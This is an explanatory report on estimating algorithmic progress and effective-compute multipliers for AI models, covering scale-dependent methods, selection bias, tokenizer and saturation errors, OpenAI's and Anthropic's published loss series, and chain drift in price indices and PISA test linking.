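Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a much-cited figure from Ho and colleagues, who had estimated that better methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation of their doubling time and gave reasons for caution. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, though early researchers rarely trained models large enough to show one. They also noted that the extrapolation ignores scale dependence, and that recent methods might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models.

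Statistical uncertainty alone makes the figure very rough. The study's 95 percent interval for the doubling time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a total gain over nine years of between 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues tested models in which scaling exponents could change over time. These fitted about as well as the model they chose, so the data could not show whether the exponents had changed. They estimated that the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and that this gain hardly varied with compute. But their formula assumed that the Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage everywhere, which left little room for the gain to grow with compute. Ho and colleagues say their later work on benchmark scores also lacked enough data to analyse scale dependence.

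The MIT total of 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better training data, better tokenization and many small innovations could account for it. But modest changes in one exponent can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860, so the gap could be as large as 45-fold or not exist at all.

J. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) examines how much progress there would have been without growth in compute, using figures from the first version of the MIT paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain grew 21,400-fold for models that kept up with the growth in training compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. These correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months, respectively. The constant-compute figures would be different at another scale.

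*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) separately criticizes the 2024 estimate for assuming that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If some have better methods, and this affects how much compute or data they use, the statistical model will give a wrong estimate of how much improvement came from methods rather than from compute or data.

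To simplify, suppose that loss depends only on the amount of training data D. Whitfill's model is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

Here t is time in years, ε is the hidden quality of a developer's methods compared with the average for that year, and the constant B sets the overall size of the loss. The rate of progress is β_year/β. If ε is related to D, an estimate of β made without observing ε will be wrong. An estimate that is too low makes progress look too fast.

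Developers with large datasets may also have better methods, which would make the study underestimate progress. But developers with better methods may instead need less data to stay ahead, which would make it overestimate progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and years from the original study and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when hidden quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much hidden quality varies, which is unknown.

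Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. They estimated a β of 0.04, but β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays the same. If selection explains the whole difference, they overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. Because the rate is exponential, the total gain would be overstated by far more than that. If the error applied to all of the progress, a 22,000-fold gain would shrink to the ninth root of 22,000, which is about 3.

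That is hard to believe, and Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate that could have many other causes. In the simplified model, selection could produce an estimate this low only if developers with 10 percent more data than the trend had methods about 9 percent less efficient. Another explanation, from Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where scaling laws with quite different exponents are hard to tell apart.

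*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the premise that developers differ. It reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability differed by a factor of up to 61 because of developers' own techniques, while progress shared by all developers amounted to a factor of 7.5 over the whole period. The compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, so the multiplier again depends heavily on the level chosen.

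A developer that compares only its own models avoids differences between companies but can still have a selection problem. If it gives its largest training budgets to the methods that did best in small tests, its biggest models will benefit from both more compute and better methods. A curve fitted to these models will be too steep, and multipliers calculated from it will be too low. Reference runs that all use one method don't have this problem. Whitfill therefore recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random.

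### Objections to the MIT experiments

Frontier models have thousands of times as many parameters as the ones in this experiment. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the papers that introduced many of these innovations used models only slightly larger than theirs. They also note that their Transformer exponent is close to the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with larger models. They had no similar check for the LSTM exponent, because they found very little research on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning at larger sizes might make the LSTM curve steeper and reduce the gap with Transformers. They cite an earlier study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, so the finding that Transformers scale better is more secure than the estimate of how much better.

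Another objection is that the experiments left out most of the recent methods. In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post that draws on the MIT results, one commenter counted more than 40 innovations in leading open models, compared with six in the experiments. A member of the MIT team replied that these methods matter but that the paper set out to explain progress up to 2023. This is a fair defence of the paper's account of the past, but it means the share of progress due to scale-dependent methods, about 90 percent in the first version, may not hold for current models.

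The most important omission for the argument about reference models is the mixture-of-experts design, which the MIT researchers did not test. They took its constant gain of 2 from earlier studies. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the gain over dense models grows with compute as a power law. For one design, they predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP. They tested this with a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. The test confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the estimate of how fast the gain grows still depends on fits to smaller models.

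A comment on the LessWrong post *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* also argues that 2 is too low. Citing another study, it puts the gain at about 3 for models that use 1/8 of their experts and 6 for those that use 1/32. Mixture-of-experts models do best with more data per active parameter, so comparisons that don't allow for this understate their advantage. In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, and leave the question to future work.

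If the gain does grow, their series of models would show some progress against dense Transformers, and the result of zero growth would apply only to a reference model that uses the same mixture-of-experts method as the series. The general point about reference models is less disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual formula, in which capability is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, is wrong because past improvements favoured large scales. As an extreme alternative, it considers capability = min(A, T) × T. Better algorithms then help only while A is below T, and if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop rising at T².

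## What happens when the measure changes or misses part of the gain

A multiplier is reliable only if the measure used to calculate it means the same thing for both models and improves whenever a model gets stronger. These conditions can fail if a developer replaces the measure partway along a chain, for example by adopting a new test set. The measure may also saturate, which happens when models are so close to the best possible score that they have little room to improve. Or it may miss part of the gain from the start. Pretraining loss, for example, does not capture gains from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

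In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for their models going back to 2022 and 2023. Both series show large gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

### Replacing the measure between links

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is easy to overlook. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity, another name for the loss, is an average over tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms of a model's probabilities add up to 900 over a passage of code. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits it into 950 and the total stays at 900, the loss rises to 0.947, a worse score, even though the model predicts the passage exactly as well as before.

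A small change in the number of tokens can greatly change a multiplier. In the earlier example, models A, B and C have losses of 2.30, 2.20 and 2.11, the irreducible loss is 1.69 and the exponent is 0.154, so the true multiplier from A to C is 11.3. If B and C use a tokenizer that produces 2 percent fewer tokens, their losses rise to 2.245 and 2.153. The first link then falls from 3.20 to 1.85 and the second from 3.53 to 3.24, so the chain gives 6.0. A direct comparison of A with C also gives 6.0, because the error is in C's own score and does not cancel.

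Most of the error enters at the comparison where the tokenizer changes, and multiplying the comparisons together carries it into every later estimate. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this error. The developer then needs a reference curve that also uses loss per character.

Changing the test data causes a different problem, because a better training method rarely helps equally with every kind of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 Transformers with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and found that the performance gaps between test sets changed with scale, so two test sets can give different multipliers for the same pair of models.

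Suppose two successive models each have 3 times the effective compute of their predecessor when measured on prose, and 5 times when measured on code. Over both links, growth is 9-fold on prose and 25-fold on code. A developer that measures the first link on prose and the second on code gets 15-fold, which is wrong for both.

Scoring all the old models again on the new test set avoids this, if they still exist. The only surviving copy of an old model may be a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training. Its loss will be somewhat higher than the finished model's, which exaggerates the growth since that model.

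A change in training can also alter how a model's loss relates to its capability. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists several ways to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product. For example, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train the model on an objective other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the developer almost no harm. If a developer made such a change between two models, deliberately or not, the estimated effective-compute gain between them would be too low.

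### Saturation

When a test saturates, the estimated multiplier for each link is lower than the one before, even if true progress is steady. Suppose a developer tests five successive models, each with 4 times the effective compute of the one before. The official answer is wrong for 5 percent of the questions, so even a perfect model scores only 95 percent. On the other questions, the first model gets 73 percent right, and each 4-fold increase raises the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 1. The developer doesn't know that some official answers are wrong and converts the raw scores into effective-compute multipliers.

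| Model | True effective compute | Score | Estimated multiple of predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69.5% | |
| 2 | 4 | 83.7% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 16 | 90.5% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 64 | 93.3% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 256 | 94.4% | 1.3 |

The chain gives 16-fold growth instead of the true 256-fold. All the errors are underestimates, so they can't cancel, and they get larger as the models improve. With a 4-fold trigger measured from the last assessed model, the developer would assess model 3 but not models 4 or 5, because it would estimate model 5's effective compute at only 2.2 times model 3's, when it is actually 16 times.

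Saturation is a practical problem for anyone testing frontier models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the latest capability update from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure", which refers to those capabilities. Evaluators usually respond by writing harder tests, which means replacing the measure.

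Loss has no ceiling of this kind, although small errors matter more as it approaches the irreducible loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives resistance to saturation as one reason for basing common limits on loss. Another is that developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it can warn of abilities nobody has tested for yet.

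### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki published OpenAI's series on 22 November 2026. It covers 13 models and uses company code that OpenAI had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest released model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

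Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines for METR, with a break in February 2026. The slope was 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 after it, which is 7.1 times as steep. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, so the break doesn't depend on it. The exact ratio varies with how the trend is drawn, and METR's range is 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

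The early slope is an average over a large drop in loss and a long plateau. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss then hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o used the newer o200k. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 3 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would equal about 0.94 in the new units. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, so its improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.034 instead of 0.006.

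An error of this kind would flatten the early part of the series. An extra 0.03 spread over the roughly three years before the break would raise the early slope by about 0.01 a year, making the later slope about five times the earlier one instead of seven. The error could not explain the steep fall in 2026, because the tokenizer changed in 2024.

More generally, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Random error from a small test set is an unlikely cause. If the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 1, even 10,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of only 0.01, while the loss fell by 0.141 from OpenAI's o3 model to GPT-6.2 Astra.

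A bias that favours newer models is harder to rule out, because all the test data are code from one company. According to Raschka, developers still have to work out how much of the training data should be code. If they raised that share, the loss would probably fall more on code than on other text. The improvement would be real, but it would exaggerate how much better the models had become in general.

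The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining really did improve quickly in 2026. Mowshowitz takes this view and attributes the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If this is right, the lack of pretraining progress in those years needs explaining as much as the rapid improvement in 2026.

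Whatever caused the break, estimating how fast effective compute grew from this series requires a scaling curve for the same code, and neither Pachocki's figures nor METR's fit provides one. The table shows what the losses would imply about effective compute for three possible values of the irreducible loss, using an exponent of 0.154 taken from the Chinchilla law.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Multiplier from GPT-4o to o3 | Multiplier from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
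|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 1.07 | 2,400 |

The first multiplier is close to 1 in every row because GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but the second could have almost any value.

### Anthropic's loss series

Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 with a loss curve for Anthropic's models. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and these values for others:

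| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Kaplan's post, that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Claude's much lower numbers therefore don't mean it is better at predicting text than OpenAI's models. A chain of comparisons can link the two companies' series only if some model has a score in both.

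Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.02 a year. From Mythos Preview to the strongest internal model, seven months later, it fell about twice as fast. This calculation uses only a few data points. If the speed-up began before April, the recent pace would also look less unusual.

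Kaplan also argues that training compute has become a much worse guide to capability than loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's reason is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. A developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it put no limits on its research. Compute still matters a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the FLOP count for one training run leaves most of that out. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering that threshold to 10^25.

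### Where loss and capability part

Loss captures improvements in pretraining methods, which a FLOP count misses, but it also leaves out a lot. Kaplan presented the losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the values that 机器之心 and Faisal report, along with Epoch AI's public scores with 90 percent intervals.

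| Model | Loss | AECI score | Epoch AI's public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9 to 138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |

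GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on the public one. The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. Epoch AI's intervals for GPT-4o and o3 are far apart, so the gap between them isn't noise, and it doesn't depend on how Anthropic runs its tests. The smaller step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 is less certain.

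Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers also began using more compute to run their models, and models started writing out their reasoning. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that such reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity either.

A chain of multipliers based on loss would therefore show almost no growth from GPT-4o to o3. Epoch AI's index gives a rough estimate of the growth it would miss. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If 14 points correspond to the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Redwood Research estimates, the 22-point gain is equivalent to about 70-fold growth. That is enough to set off a 4-fold trigger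 three times, while the loss-based multiplier of between 1.02 and 1.07 would not set it off at all.

Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. Assuming an irreducible loss of 0.5, o3 would appear to have 65 percent of GPT-4.5's effective compute. Under a rule like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which applied to models "comparable or greater" in effective compute, a developer relying on loss could exempt the stronger model because it looked weaker.

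### A shared error that precise measurement cannot remove

The effect on a chain is easiest to follow with logarithms. Let P_i be the part of model i's log effective compute that comes from pretraining, and R_i the part that comes from everything afterwards. The true growth over a chain of n links is

(P_n − P_0) + (R_n − R_0)

A loss-based chain gives only the first bracket. The second bracket is the drift, the gap between the chained estimate and the true growth. Measuring the losses more precisely improves P but does not change the drift.

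If later training added the same R to every model, the second bracket would be zero and the chain would be correct. This may be why loss worked well as a guide when developers used fairly similar post-training. Error accumulates when R grows from one model to the next, as it did from GPT-4o to o1 and from o1 to o3. Each link then omits some of the growth, so the errors all go in the same direction, like any shared error. The total error depends on how much R grew between the first model and the last, and releasing more models in between doesn't add to it.

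A closure check based on loss won't reveal the problem, because the chain and the direct comparison both leave out R. The developer needs a second measure that covers the finished models. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a different, partial safeguard. It required an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, whatever the effective-compute estimate.

The direction of the error is known in most cases. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A high multiplier based on loss is therefore a good reason to assess a model, but a low one is a poor reason to skip the assessment. A limit on loss alone could also lead developers to build on smaller pretrained models and use more reinforcement learning, shifting growth to where loss doesn't measure it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning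 and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

An index also measures only what its tests cover, and its scores depend on how the developer runs the model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's comparison ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI models in their public one. Part of any gap between the companies may therefore come from the configuration. Changing the configuration between links in a chain of one company's models would have the same effect as replacing the measure.

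### Why loss and capability indices disagree about the pace

Loss and the indices also show progress speeding up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the index scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suggests was the same effect arriving later. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat during the first speed-up in its index scores. Techkoll reports that when the loss started to fall quickly in early 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a matching break in trend.

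METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note on 5 December 2026. According to Techkoll, they think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a task. A model that gets better at using these tokens can score higher on benchmarks while its loss barely changes. The balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both abilities, while loss reflects only how well a model predicts text.

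An index could rise steadily while the loss falls unevenly, if better use of output tokens made up the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's models gained 14 index points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, better prediction contributed 2 points and better use of output tokens contributed 12. In 2026, better prediction contributed 10 and better use of output tokens contributed 4. The index would rise in a straight line, while the loss would barely fall in 2025 and then fall steeply in 2026.

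This explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports. The explanation requires gains from output tokens to have slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, which would be something of a coincidence. The indices may also be too noisy to show a recent break, or their tests may not measure the abilities that better pretraining brings.

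A result from Epoch AI fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures when reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, a developer could get a much smaller multiplier for the same two models by limiting how the models may work on the task.

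If METR's hypothesis is right, a developer also couldn't fix a loss-based comparison by multiplying every link by the same allowance for later training. An allowance large enough for the links from GPT-4o to o3, where loss captured almost none of the gain, would be too large for the links of 2026, when more of the progress came from pretraining and was already reflected in the loss.

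## Measured drift in price indices and educational tests

Two older fields have measured how far chained comparisons drift. Statistical offices chain price comparisons from month to month to track inflation, and testing organisations link successive versions of a test so that scores from different years share one scale. Both have enough data to check a chain against a more direct comparison.

### Chained and direct price indices

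A price index compares what a basket of goods costs in two periods. The Laspeyres index uses the basket that people bought in the earlier period:

Laspeyres index = cost of the earlier basket at later prices / cost of the earlier basket at earlier prices

A direct index compares the first period with the last in one step. A chained index multiplies the indices between neighbouring periods, and each link uses a new basket. The two should agree, and if every price returns to its starting level, the chain should return to 1. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, use a formal version of this requirement called the multiperiod identity test. For three periods it is

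P(1→2) × P(2→3) × P(3→1) = 1

where P is the index between two periods. This is a closure check, and an index that fails it has chain drift.

Suppose coffee and tea both cost 1 per packet, and in week 1 buyers take one packet of each. In week 2 coffee goes on sale at 0.5, and they buy ten packets of coffee and one of tea. In week 3 coffee costs 1 again. The first link uses the week 1 basket and equals (0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75. The second uses the week 2 basket and equals (10 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 1.83. The chained index ends at 0.75 × 1.83 = 1.375, a rise of 37.5 percent, while the direct index is 1 because both prices are back at their week 1 levels.

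The chained index drifts because the weights change between links. Coffee makes up half of spending when its price falls but five-sixths when its price rises, so the rise counts for more. If buyers then go back to one packet of each and the shop repeats the sale, the index rises by another 37.5 percent, and after five sales it stands at 4.9.

Economists can partly correct this drift with the Fisher index. It is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres index and the Paasche index, which uses the later period's basket instead of the earlier one. In the example, the chained Fisher index ends at exactly 1 if buyers go straight back to one packet of each in week 3. But people who have just bought ten packets of coffee may not need any for a while. If they buy none in week 3 and one packet in week 4, the chained Fisher index ends at 0.87, which is 13 percent too low.

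The drift can also go the other way. If the sale lasts two weeks and buyers react a week late to both its start and its end, the Fisher chain ends at 1.375. The direction of the drift depends on how buyers respond to prices, so a statistician can't correct it with a fixed allowance.

### Drift in supermarket data

Ivancic and colleagues measured the problem with scanner data, which shops collect at the checkout. The data covered 65 weeks of sales in 1997 and 1998 at more than 100 stores in an Australian city, with over 8,000 products in 19 categories such as bread, butter and toilet paper. They calculated direct and chained indices quarterly, monthly and weekly. The table shows their Laspeyres indices averaged across the 19 categories, with 100 meaning no price change. These chains include only products on sale in both the first and the last period, so new products can't explain the gap between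 the two columns.

| Period | Links in chain | Direct index | Chained index | Drift per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 4 | 102.2 | 102.9 | 0.2% |
| Month | 14 | 102.9 | 112.5 | 0.6% |
| Week | 64 | 103.8 | 269.1 | 1.5% |

Prices rose by about 4 percent according to the direct weekly index, but by 169 percent according to the chained one. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that an average error of only 1.5 percent per link was enough to produce this gap. Someone looking at a single link would probably miss an error of that size. Shorter periods also made each link worse, because a brief sale dominates a week's figures but largely averages out over a quarter.

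Some products drift far more than the average. For toilet paper, with each store's products counted separately, the chained Laspeyres index rose by 7 percent when Ivancic and colleagues used quarterly data and by 11,855 percent when they used weekly data. The chained Fisher index drifted much less, but it still showed toilet paper prices rising by 0.4 percent with quarterly data, falling by 1.4 percent with monthly data and falling by 20 percent with weekly data.

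These figures come from the working paper. The 2011 journal version, *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, reports that the choice of time period changed chained-index estimates by 0.28 to 29.73 percent for a Fisher-type index and by 14.88 to more than 46,000 percent for the other type.

A direct index would avoid chain drift, but as products come and go, fewer and fewer of those on sale today were also on sale in the first period. The number of product codes in the United States grew from 950,000 in January 1990 to 1,650,000 in September 1995. De Haan and van der Grient (2011) explain in *Eliminating chain drift in price indexes based on scanner data* that frequent chaining was the usual response to this turnover, because neighbouring months have the most products in common. AI developers link neighbouring models for much the same reason.

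### Multilateral indices

Ivancic and colleagues proposed borrowing a method that economists already used to compare prices between countries. A multilateral index uses the data from all periods at once, instead of only two at a time. Their version, GEKS (after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc), combines every possible route between two periods. For periods j and k among M periods, it is

GEKS(j→k) = [P(j→1)P(1→k) × P(j→2)P(2→k) × … × P(j→M)P(M→k)]^(1/M)

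Here P is the Fisher index. Each pair of factors compares j with k through one intermediate period, and GEKS is the geometric mean of all these comparisons. The resulting index is transitive. Within the set of periods, multiplying the index from j to l by the index from l to k always gives the index from j to k, so chained and direct comparisons are equal.

In the coffee example with four weeks, GEKS gives exactly 1 between weeks 1 and 4, where the Fisher chain gave 0.87. Because GEKS is transitive, its comparisons are consistent with each other, but they can still be wrong. Between weeks 1 and 3 it gives 0.965, although the prices are the same, because one of the four routes passes through the sale. Białek points out that all the commonly used multilateral indices share this fault, so they may not return to 1 when prices return to their original levels but quantities don't.

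Ivancic and colleagues found that the chained monthly Fisher index was below their GEKS benchmark in at least 15 of the 19 categories, by up to 5 percent after 15 months. They also tried a regression that gives each product and each period its own effect on the logarithm of price. For the two categories they tested, toilet paper and butter, its monthly results differed from GEKS by about 0.5 percent on average. Unlike GEKS, the regression gives a standard error for each period's price level.

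Each new month of data changes the GEKS figures for all earlier months, but statistical agencies traditionally don't revise a published consumer price index (CPI). Ivancic and colleagues therefore recalculated GEKS each month over the latest 13 months and used only the newest monthly change to extend the published series. The result stayed within 0.2 percent of the full GEKS index. This is a weak test of long-run drift because the data covered only 15 months, so the 13-month window moved only twice.

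Joining windows creates a chain again, though each link now uses more data. *Controlling drift when extending index series of consumer price change over time* confirms that the joined series is no longer transitive, so drift is possible again. According to Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2023), this drift is much smaller than the explosive drift of traditional chaining. Antonio Chessa of Statistics Netherlands has proposed linking each new window to a previously published figure, such as the one from a year before, instead of to recalculated figures. Chessa reports that this leaves no drift over the length of the window.

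Several statistical offices have adopted multilateral methods for scanner data:

- The Netherlands uses the Geary–Khamis method, which works out a reference price for each product over the whole window. The windows typically cover 25 months, according to Chessa (2026), in *Index methodology for transaction data in the Dutch CPI*.
- Luxembourg switched to a form of GEKS with a 25-month window in January 2021, as Radjabov and Ferring (2021), in *The Implementation of a Multilateral Price Index Method for Scanner Data*, describe.
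- The United Kingdom's statistics office, ONS, chose a form of GEKS with a 25-month window. It joins each new window to the published series by averaging over the possible linking months.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics also uses multilateral methods, and its *Use of transaction data in the Australian CPI* lists freedom from chain drift among their advantages. The offices agree on using multilateral methods but not on which formula to use. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) attribute the disagreement to a lack of systematic evidence on how the methods perform, and compare the leading ones on eight years of data for 178 product categories.

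### How common questions link tests

Testing organisations can't reuse a whole test, because questions leak and go out of date, but two different tests are never equally hard. They usually deal with this by repeating some questions. Since these questions are the same on both tests, a change in how well people answer them should reflect a difference in the people rather than the test.

Suppose two groups take different 100-question tests that share 20 questions. Both groups average 60 out of 100, but the first averages 12 right on the shared questions and the second averages 14. If the shared questions are typical of the first test, the second group would have scored about 70 on it. The second test is therefore about 10 points harder, and the examiner can add 10 points to its scores to put them on the first test's scale.

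Now suppose one of the shared questions had leaked, and half of the second group got it right only because of the leak. Without the leak, the group would have averaged 13.5 correct answers on the shared questions, so the correct adjustment is 7.5 points. Every score on the second test is 2.5 points too high, and so is every score on a later test that examiners link to it.

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, works on the same principle with a more elaborate model. The model estimates the probability of a right answer from the student's proficiency, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones. According to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, 74 of the 234 mathematics questions in 2022 came from earlier tests, as did all the reading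 and science questions. The OECD first kept the repeated questions at their 2018 values and estimated values only for the new ones. It then stopped holding some of the old values fixed where they no longer matched students' answers.

Other tests rely on more overlap. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* reports that PIRLS and TIMSS, two international tests of schoolchildren, are each designed to share 60 percent of their questions with their next round. As a result, the 2007 and 2011 rounds of TIMSS had 126 eighth-grade mathematics questions in common.

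### Link error in PISA

A link error is the uncertainty that comes from placing two tests on one scale. To estimate it, the OECD takes students' answers from an earlier round and scores them again with the question values from the latest round. Each country then has two average scores for the same students, the original and the new one. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* defines the variance of the link as

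link error² = (1/G) × Σ (original average − new average)²

where the sum runs over G countries. If the new question values changed nothing, the link error would be zero.

The link error for reading between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points, according to the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019). The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students around age 15 gain about 20 points in a year of school, so the link error is about a fifth of a school year's gain.

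The OECD adds the link error to the other uncertainties in a country's trend:

standard error of the change = √(s_old² + s_new² + link error²)

Suppose a country's average has a standard error of 2.5 points in each round. Without the link error, the standard error of the change would be 3.5 points, and a fall of 8 points would be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. With a link error of 3.93 points, the standard error rises to 5.3 points, and a fall would have to exceed 10 points to be significant.

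A developer could use the same formula for the logarithm of a multiplier. If each of two models has a 10 percent error in its score, and a change of test set between them adds 20 percent, the total error is about 24 percent. Leaving out the error from the test set change would give 14 percent.

In PISA, too, a longer span does not always mean a larger error. The table gives the link errors, in points, between each earlier round and 2018.

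| Earlier round | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 | – | – |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

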